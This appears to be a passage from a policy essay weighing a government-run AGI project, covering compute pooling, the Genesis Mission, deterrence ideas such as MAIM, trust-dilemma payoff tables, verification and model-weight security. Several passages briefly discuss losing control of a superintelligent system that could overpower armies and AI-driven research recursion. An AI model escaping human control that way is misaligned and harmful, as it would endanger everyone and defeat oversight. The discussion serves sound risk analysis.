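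Slower research could cancel the benefit of pooling compute within a few years. Suppose that pooling gives the project 4.5 times as much compute as the largest company would have had, and that hardware then grows equally fast either way. Suppose also that better methods triple what competing companies can do with the same chips each year, but only double what the merged project can do. The project's advantage would then shrink by a factor of 1.5 every year and disappear after log 4.5 / log 1.5 ≈ 3.7 years. A project that began in January 2027 would fall behind in the second half of 2030. These rates are invented, and nobody knows how much a merger would slow research. But the pattern is plausible, because pooling provides a one-time gain while the loss of competition slows progress every year. Pooling therefore makes most sense to someone who expects AGI very soon, and less to someone who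 accepts the Metaculus date of 2032.

Staff departures would make the damage worse, because a government can move chips by order but can't make researchers stay. Some would leave because they dislike secrecy or military work, and others because they had lost shares worth more than their salaries. A few would probably start new companies, which would be useful competition unless the project had taken all the chips.

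### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the missing finish line

By 1942, physicists knew what an atomic bomb had to do and which problems they had to solve, such as enriching the uranium and shaping the explosives. They could test a bomb by detonating it. The Apollo programme had an equally clear goal, to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home. AGI has no agreed test, so managers of an AGI project could spend years improving a system without being able to show whether they had finished.

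Ball also doubted that AGI would be much like a bomb. He compared it to electricity and computers, which armies depend on but nobody would have tried to develop in one secret programme. The comparison is reasonable for AI that spreads gradually through the economy, but less convincing for a system that could take over most AI research, because a single laboratory's progress might then matter a great deal.

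In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) offer a way to judge when a crash programme could work. They describe a "runway", a stage at which researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and mostly engineering remains. Before then, money has little effect. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935. They also describe a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. The larger the surface area, the more progress extra money buys.

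Governments can misjudge when to start a programme. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, pursuing something like AGI, and was far too early. Levin and Maas also acknowledge that there may never be a runway, if AGI depends on one last discovery that suddenly makes existing technology much more capable. They list six signs that a runway has appeared, and the right-hand column below shows how far each is met, based on what is known in late 2026.

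| Sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Well-defined sub-problems that add up to AGI | Missing, since there is no agreed description of the finished system |
| A known relation between resources and results | Partial. More compute reliably reduces a model's prediction errors, but nobody knows what level of error would amount to AGI |
| Progress that depends on equipment more than on rare insights | Mostly present |
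| Several approaches that teams can try in parallel | Present, and rival companies are already trying them |
| Quick feedback from experiments | Present for software and mathematics, weaker for work in the physical world |
| Laboratories and governments acting as if AGI is within reach | Present among companies, doubtful among governments |

The last sign has changed most. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway was probably still some way off, partly because no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year. They reasoned that rich technology companies would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was close. Those companies are now investing far more.

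This evidence supports the idea that AGI has become an engineering problem, but it weakens the case for a state project. Levin and Maas define a sprint as a programme with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones, "effectively beyond the means of the private sector." The four technology companies plan to spend an average of about $181 billion each in 2026. Ten times that is $1.8 trillion a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP, which is 15 times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. No government has proposed spending close to that much, and there would not be enough chips to buy.

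Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, would change the model instead of the budget. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue for a public, civilian effort like Apollo. They give it seven aims:

- spreading AI through the economy, with education and local offices that help small businesses adopt it
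- civilian uses, such as health care and teaching
- research into technical approaches that companies neglect
- safety and security research
- a national store of data, including records of how experts solve problems
- more electricity, especially from nuclear power
- diplomacy to prevent a dangerous race with China

They expect secrecy to make the public distrust AI, as the association with nuclear weapons hurt nuclear power. They also fear the United States could lose a race that depended on construction, because China was adding generating capacity five times as fast.

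Chessen and Martell put Apollo's annual cost at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, half of Berg and Ho's figure, which covers all of NASA. With the smaller share, Berg and Ho's training run would have been half the size, and the project would have gained about six months less.

Chessen and Martell's programme resembles Apollo more in its openness than in its purpose. Apollo had one goal and a deadline, so it could neglect everything else. A programme with seven aims would have no single moment of success, and several of the aims would do little to bring AGI closer. Chessen and Martell would probably accept this, because they think the country that uses AI best will benefit more than the one that invents it. That is a respectable reason for a national programme, but accepting it means giving up the premise that the programme would win a race. Research into neglected approaches is an exception, because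 it could prove decisive if the companies' methods stopped working.

### The Genesis Mission so far

The United States already has a national AI programme, but it aims to apply AI to science, not to build AGI. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. It gives the secretary of energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days to try to show a first working version of a shared computing platform on at least one of them. The order provides no money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

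Funding for the Genesis Mission has come in stages. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced over $320 million from funds it already had, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). It followed in March with a call for research proposals worth $293 million. In July the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies and the first 278 projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's challenges range from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components. The Defense Department expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

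The $5 billion may not all be additional money for research. The White House did not say how much of it was new or over what period it would be spent. Liu reported in April that the president's budget request would cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in one year. If Congress agreed, the foundation would lose nearly as much each year as all the agencies together had promised to Genesis.

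In October, eleven companies pledged a further $2.4 billion. The conservative site Townhall ran a column crediting the sum to "several leading developers", but most of it came from chipmakers. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* gives this breakdown:

| Companies | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
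| Anthropic and Google | $150 million each |
| AMP and Emerald AI | $100 million each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron | $50 million each |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build frontier models, pledged $500 million, about a fifth of the $2.4 billion pledged by 11 companies. The companies promised computing credits and software tools instead of cash, and the White House did not explain how it valued them or when the companies would deliver them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. If the values are list prices, the pledges will cost the companies less than $2.4 billion. Some of the pledges may overlap with the $800 million in support from partners that the Department of Energy (2026) had announced in July. Even at face value, the October pledges equal about a third of one per cent of the four technology companies'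 planned spending for the year.

So far the announcements describe projects, partners and computers more than discoveries. That is normal for a research programme a year after its launch, and the department has given itself a decade to reach its main goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering. The first large round of projects came eight months after the order. xAI built Colossus in about half that time, but choosing among scientists' proposals is a different task from installing chips, so the comparison doesn't show that officials were slow. Genesis also provides no evidence that the government could do AI companies' work faster than they do, and it depends on those companies. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reported that large teams had to include an industry partner to apply for the $293 million. The department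 is also building its new Lux, Equinox and Solstice machines with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle.

### A publicly built alternative

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, argues that the government should depend less on companies. It proposes that the state own and operate cloud infrastructure, data and models alongside private ones, and regulate private AI companies like public utilities. Supporters of the proposal argue that officials could then pursue national goals without worrying that a contractor might withdraw an essential service, and could study the safety of advanced models directly. They also expect skilled public employees to judge companies' offers better and to cost less than contractors.

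Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers as a contractor, attacked the paper almost line by line. He called the idea of affordable, mission-driven AI experts absurd, arguing that the government would have to pay some researchers more than the president to compete with companies, and that they would still have to work in an organisation that decides slowly. He pointed out that government work can stop when Congress fails to pass a budget, whereas a company's shareholders would never tolerate a data centre full of idle chips. He also challenged government laboratories to train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running it for a few steps and writing a paper about it.

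Lockwood argues from experience and gives few figures, but his account of pay and budgets is hard to dismiss. The problems he describes would apply to any AGI project with government employees, though a project that hired companies under multiyear contracts would avoid some of them. He also argues that Apollo and the Manhattan Project are poor guides to an AGI project because nobody could make money by going to the Moon or building a nuclear weapon, so the government had no commercial rivals for talent. AI, by contrast, improves products that are already profitable.

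Lockwood is less persuasive on the government's independence from companies. He asked when a major technology company had ever withheld something important from the government over a political disagreement, and couldn't imagine a successful one doing so. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's conditions for military use of Claude came close to that. A public model could protect the government in such a dispute even if it were a year or two behind the best private ones, and it would cost far less than a leading one. Lockwood's objection that the government can't match the leading companies applies much more strongly to a project that has to reach AGI first than to a model like this.

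## How rival states would respond

If a government programme could reach AGI sooner than companies, rival governments would probably notice, and they would have reasons to copy it, steal from it or try to stop it. The case for a programme therefore needs a fifth premise, that the rivals' response would not cancel the gain. The best-known challenge to this premise is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. All three want the United States to stay competitive in AI, but they think an open bid for dominance would invite attack.

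### Why a rival might act first

Their argument looks at an American superintelligence project from Beijing:

1. If the Americans lose control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else.
2. If the Americans keep control, they can use the system to dominate China.
3. China is badly off either way, so it has reason to disable the project before it is finished.
4. American leaders can work this out for themselves, so they have reason not to start.

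The same reasoning applies to Washington's view of a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They describe possible responses escalating from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM borrows the idea that vulnerability can keep the peace. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, and to build them far from cities so that an attack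 would kill fewer people.

Under MAIM, states threaten to respond to a project that has not yet produced anything, based on a guess about what it will produce, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an unmistakable event, a nuclear attack. The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* offer less support for MAIM than they first appear to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened and both countries got the bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

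### What the threat depends on

For MAIM to work, each state must know roughly how far its rival's AI has progressed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that spying on most AI companies is easy and that satellites could find a giant government facility. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to help design the next model. If the commissioner Michael Kuiken is right that Americans should not rely on their intelligence agencies to detect Chinese progress, an American threat of sabotage would fail when it was needed.

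Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day examine a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing any secrets. They admit this is speculative.

A rival must also be able to disrupt a programme it has detected. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme. They also find it hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they accept that a government might take the risk if it had clear evidence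 that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Even a successful attack might only delay the project, because its staff could start again from copies of the model's weights kept elsewhere. A delay of a few months could still be worth a lot to a country that was a few months behind.

Barnett and Scher add that an AI project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. Hendrycks and his co-authors largely accept this. They want companies to protect their weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider protection against the most capable states implausible. Such protection could take years and would drive away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of research staff at most American AI companies.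 Their advice makes sense within the theory, but Congress would be hard to persuade, because it would be funding a programme that Chinese spies could enter.

The hardest requirement to meet is a known threshold for action. With no agreed test for AGI, two governments could easily disagree about how close a project was. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all the research that produces the next AI systems. But a laboratory can approach that point gradually, with people doing slightly less of the work each month. The proposed remedy is for governments to tell each other in advance which activities would provoke which response. That would help, though it assumes they can agree on how to measure those activities. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning because training runs often fail by themselves, so a victim might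 mistake an attack for a fault, or blame an ordinary fault on a rival.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claimed in March 2025 that MAIM already described relations between the leading AI powers. If so, it has not deterred American companies from building larger data centres and more capable models. Chinese leaders may not think that superintelligence is near, which would fit their public emphasis on industry. Or they may doubt that OpenAI or Google intends to dominate China. They would find it hard to doubt a government programme that announced that intention. Such a programme would also be easier to attack. Its main advantage in speed would come from pooling the companies' chips, which would give a rival one target instead of several.

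### Responses short of an attack

China could respond to an American programme by putting more effort into stealing weights and research, or by starting its own programme, rather than by sabotage. Rendall and his co-authors think China might feel compelled to race if it became convinced that the United States was racing.

A small reduction in China's lag would undo much of the benefit. Suppose China responded by moving its scarce chips into one project and cut its lag from six months to three. With capability doubling every four months, the American advantage would fall from 2.8 times to 1.7. The American programme might still reach AGI earlier than companies would have, but with a smaller lead than the companies have today. People who want AGI soon for its medical or economic benefits might not mind, but the programme would have made things worse for those who want it to be ahead of China.

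Taiwan is a further source of danger, because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Rendall and his co-authors argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Such a war could cut off the American project's own supply of chips.

These responses seem more likely than a missile strike, and they don't require an agreed threshold. They also make the fifth premise look weak, even if MAIM's account of sabotage is wrong.

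### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a related argument without claiming to know how AI will develop. They take the beliefs of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence and ask what else would follow if those beliefs were true. There are two of them:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its abilities must improve very suddenly, or rivals would keep up. It must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, or rivals could still threaten to retaliate.
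- States are fairly rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival. Otherwise, China would have no motive to race and the United States would have no race to win.

If both beliefs are true, a nuclear-armed rival should see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might prefer a limited attack now, with some risk of escalation, to permanent weakness later. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence was, but that contradicts the second belief. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, power use and staff would reveal it. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves. In that case the race would be very close, and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

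Theft creates a similar problem, because China can keep up if its spies can get into the project but has more reason to use force if they cannot.

If advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could overpower every army could overpower the army of the country that built it. And if its abilities improved suddenly enough to leave all rivals behind, safety researchers would have very little time to adapt their methods. Competition could lead officials to accept the danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that countries in an AI race might tolerate a chance of disaster above one in ten.

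Katzke and Futerman's last objection to a race is that even a controlled superintelligence might give a few people inside the winning country too much power.

Their argument is strong against anyone who is sure of both beliefs, but it has a gap. They say the United States would have no reason to race against a rival that did not understand superintelligence. But the rival could come to understand it later, and an American official might reasonably want to finish before the Chinese government took the idea seriously. A quiet effort would then be safer than a publicised one, so this reasoning gives little support to a programme that Congress debates in public and names after the Manhattan Project.

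One war game offers thin evidence of how governments would behave. Players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but they were not risking their own cities, and the rules may have led them to take the power of advanced AI for granted. Rendall and his co-authors think real politicians are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely for now.

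In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered the most direct reply to the worry about safety. He argued that a large American lead would give the United States time to slow down when the danger was greatest, and the bargaining power to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and his co-authors object that this assumes China would not attack first or refuse the terms afterwards. It also assumes that the government would use its lead for safety, but a president who had justified the programme as a race might find it hard to slow down.

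### Two kinds of dilemma

Many people think an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather show restraint as long as the other does too. The table uses their illustrative scores, where higher is better and the American score comes first. (Their own table makes sense only if the column player's score comes first.)

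**Trust dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. The payoff for racing alone is low because the winner still faces the risk of war or of losing control of its AI. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

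Raising the reward for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **The United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each now do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1, when each would have got 10 if neither had raced.

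In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the other side is keeping its promise does not help, because each side would still gain by cheating. Someone has to make cheating less attractive, for example by punishing it. MAIM would do this if it worked, since a state that expects sabotage expects to gain less from racing. In a trust dilemma, reassurance can be enough, because neither side wants to cheat unless it thinks the other will.

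The scores also show how much reassurance a state needs. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. The United States can then expect 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* if it races. Holding back is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9.

An 11 per cent chance that China would keep its word would be enough, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect.

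But these scores make being left behind only slightly worse than a race, 0 instead of 1. People who favour racing think being left behind would be a catastrophe. If the United States scores −50 for holding back alone, holding back is its better choice only if 60*p* − 50 > 1 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that its rival also holds back. That requires *p* to be above about 86 per cent. The situation is still a trust dilemma, but only a very reliable system of inspection would persuade the United States to hold back.

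Katzke and Futerman give another example of the same difficulty. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, with results that American leaders consider equally bad. It builds superintelligence because that seems the smaller risk. Better information about China could reverse the decision if it lowered the second estimate to below 10 per cent.

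*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Models like these can show that selfish states could choose restraint, but the results depend on the scores assigned to each outcome, which nobody has measured.

### Whether anyone could check

The best reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that neither country can yet prove that it is holding back. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium for this reason. They argue that militaries want the abilities it would restrict, and that each side would continue in secret for fear that the other was doing the same.

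Arms control has often failed over inspections. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. Inspections work best when a forbidden activity looks different from permitted ones and has little to do with the rest of the economy or the armed forces. General AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on a system that did not exist. They would supplement satellite observation with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips.

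This was easier to believe in 2024. In 2026, American companies are building enormous data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, and an inspector would have to tell whether a company was developing a product for office workers or an early stage of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or ways of spreading a training run over many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and his co-authors expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

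*Superintelligence Strategy* criticises a moratorium as impossible to verify, yet it treats AI projects as visible enough to sabotage. If Chinese spies can tell when an American project is becoming dangerous, they can also tell whether it has stopped. A treaty does work better with evidence that both sides accept, whereas a government can act on secret intelligence without showing it to anyone. Even so, anyone who trusts MAIM should be fairly optimistic about checking compliance with an agreement.

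### A project shared with allies

Besides pursuing a national programme or a treaty, the United States could develop frontier AI in partnership with allied governments and leading companies. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) and compares the plan with private and national projects on seven criteria. In his ranking below, 1 is best.

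| Criterion | What it means | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves cannot get the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Developers release a system only after rigorous tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It carries little risk of instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
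| Not prone to misuse | Its owners are unlikely to use it to control or harm people | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five criteria, but the ranks do not show how large the gaps are or which criteria matter most. The ranks are also Belfield's own judgements, and he notes that researchers disagree on the answers.

His best argument for the allied project is that it would be harder to use for a surprise attack. A president could secretly order a national project to prepare one, but would find it harder to hide the plan if allied governments and companies had to take part. The members would also need to tell each other when a training run was due, how much compute it would use and how risky it looked, and they could share some of this with China as reassurance.

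Parts of the plan weaken that reassurance. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and only consult its allies, who could object or leave but could not veto an attack. He also wants the project to have a clear lead and, in time, first claim on the best chips, which would keep China away from the frontier. By the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a clear lead provokes sabotage, and Chinese leaders may find a lead held by the United States and most of its allies even more alarming than one held by the United States alone.

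Allies have a stronger reason than China to like the plan. A country such as South Korea, which has no access to Claude Mythos, could get the weights of a shared model for licensed use at home. The United States would gain money, electricity and the cooperation of the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies that dominate parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot and investing more only if it goes well. He bases the plan on the F-35 fighter programme, which ran late and over budget, and in which the United States worked with allies who received different levels of access according to what they paid.

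An allied project can work only if America's allies are willing to pay for a system they do not control and the American government keeps sharing it with them. The European Union's effort to depend less on American cloud companies suggests that trust is limited even among allies.

### Including rivals, or agreeing on a limit

China would have less reason to sabotage a multinational project if it took part. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would expose valuable secrets to theft. Hendrycks and his colleagues add that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium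 than in a national project.

A project of this kind would need joint custody of the weights and agreement on when to train or release a model. Chips could help enforce that agreement. Belfield describes a system, intended for his separate proposal on chip controls, in which a large training run could start only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Even with a shared laboratory, the members would still need inspections to be sure that nobody was running a second, secret project at home.

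An agreed limit needs the same inspections as a shared laboratory, but not the laboratory itself. Barnett and Scher would start with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments monitor frontier AI and stop it if they chose to. They want governments to use it eventually, for a halt that could last decades. A government that disagrees with the halt could still want the switch, just as a country that expects no epidemic can still want a quarantine plan. The government would need to know where the large stocks of chips were, have some way to check what they were being used for, and decide beforehand how to respond to a violation.

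Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt, but high under both a US national project and a standoff based on sabotage. They work for an institute that favours a halt, and their ratings assume that governments have already set one up. The attempt could fail, and a government that kept its promise while a rival cheated would be in the worst position in the table. Katzke and Futerman want a narrower treaty that covers only frontier general-purpose systems, with separate agreements for military drones, cyberweapons and biological risks. This would give inspectors less to check and let most of the industry continue its work.

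### What Washington and Beijing have done

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November, when Shenzhen hosts the APEC summit. Axios and Reuters reported that the United States said both governments had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. China's statement a day later referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

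The official American term now covers AI in general, so its use does not prove that the talks are about machines more capable than people. China's plainer name also does not show that it wants to avoid that subject.

An incident channel would be useful even to governments that agreed on nothing else. If a Chinese data centre failed during a tense week, Chinese officials could ask Washington about it before deciding that they were under attack. The channel would not show either side what the other was training. The two countries' other signals are mixed. Rendall and his co-authors note that the United States has loosened its chip controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. If the United States publicly declared a programme to reach AGI first, that would be a much clearer signal,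 and Chinese officials would be less likely to believe any reassurance sent through the channel.

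## Whether advanced AI is safer in government or private hands

Even if rival states did nothing, an American programme would be a mistake if officials let spies copy the technology, tested it carelessly or turned it on their own citizens. The case for a programme therefore needs a sixth premise, that the government would hold advanced AI safely and lawfully. Supporters don't have to prove that it would do so perfectly, because the fair comparison is with the private companies that hold the technology now, which have faults of their own.

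### Why Aschenbrenner expected the state to take charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for the government in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls himself a believer in the private sector and has no illusions about officials. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, and a lead of a few months could settle a war.
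2. Foreign intelligence services will therefore do everything they can to steal it. A company cannot hold them off without vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only the state can provide.
3. Whoever commands the system will have something like a nuclear arsenal. No chief executive or non-profit board should have that power, whereas democracies have long experience of controlling armies.
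4. Developers will face life-or-death decisions on poor information, such as whether to delay a training run when the safety tests are ambiguous and China may have stolen the last model. Companies that compete with each other will find it hard to slow down together.
5. Once officials understand this, they will take charge.

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft alone is almost enough to require a government project. The fifth step, which he calls his main claim, is a forecast. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and a project to get under way between late 2026 and 2028. The project would not have to involve nationalisation, since the leading companies might instead "voluntarily" merge and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while Congress paid trillions of dollars for chips and power.

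By December 2026 nothing of this kind existed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still releasing rival models, and the administration relied mostly on voluntary arrangements with them. Official language had moved in the direction he predicted. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared that America was in a race for global dominance in AI. But the plan consisted of 103 recommendations with near-term goals, and agencies had made varying progress on them by August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true, but only if the companies gave up their independence quickly.

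Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted another of his predictions, that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. People outside the intelligence agencies can't easily check whether this happened, because skilled spies leave no trace. Chinese models were still some months behind at that date, which is weak evidence against a wholesale theft of weights. But China could also have stolen research ideas and lacked the chips to make full use of them.

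### Whether a takeover is inevitable

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay written in reply, accepts that investment in AI will soar, that AGI will follow and that armies will depend on it. Like Dean Ball, it compares AI to electricity, which the American government still buys as a customer. The Pentagon kept the B-2 bomber secret by protecting the last few steps of production, and did not need to protect the power stations that supplied the factory. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls nearly the whole production chain.

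The comparison with electricity works if a model is a raw material that needs other software and secret information before it becomes a weapon. The essay cites Aschenbrenner's own figures, in which GPT-4 could solve about 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems alone, and between 14 and 23 per cent with the added software of a coding agent called Devin.

One commenter objected that this additional software is easy to copy, since a few engineers at his company had built some in a few months. If he is right, hiding the last steps would not hold China back for long, and the parts worth protecting are the chips and the trained model. The state would then have good reason to guard the model's weights, but it would not need to own them, because governments already impose security rules on private factories that make secret aircraft.

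### Protection against theft

RAND has described five levels of security for AI developers, based on 38 ways of attacking a developer. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading companies at about level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a well-resourced state. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that level 5 could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* confirms that the best current practice does not reach level 5.

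AI companies have had embarrassing security lapses well short of a state attack. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day the company announced its limited release. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the much broader claim that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory, but concedes that securing a national project "wouldn't be easy."

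The government's record supports that concession. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts attribute to the NSA, and North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2017 WikiLeaks published tools that a CIA programmer had copied. The last two cases are similar to the theft of a model, because someone copied digital weapons from agencies that specialise in secrecy. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, since agencies rarely publicise the thefts they prevent. But anyone who thinks companies can't protect a model from Chinese intelligence needs another reason to think a federal laboratory could.

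A single state project would at least give thieves fewer targets. Suppose each of three companies has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent.

If the thief needs only one of the three models, merging the companies reduces the risk of theft as long as the merged project's own risk stays below 49 per cent. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why that risk might be high. A state project would attract earlier and more serious attacks. It might also have more people and buildings, and therefore more weak points, than the companies it replaced.

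The government could instead make the companies improve their security, or provide it for them. If that cut each company's risk from 20 to 5 per cent, the chance of losing at least one model would fall to about 14 per cent. A merged project would be justified on security grounds only if its risk were lower than that.

### Care in testing

A state monopoly would partly remove the competition that pushes companies to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could set a single threshold for stopping work without worrying that the least careful company would pull ahead. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it. But competition has not made every company equally careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.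 A state project would have a single standard of care, which could be as high as the best company's or as low as the worst company's.

Forethought adds that competition can give companies reasons to be cautious. They look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible, and customers may prefer a safer product if they can tell which one is safer.

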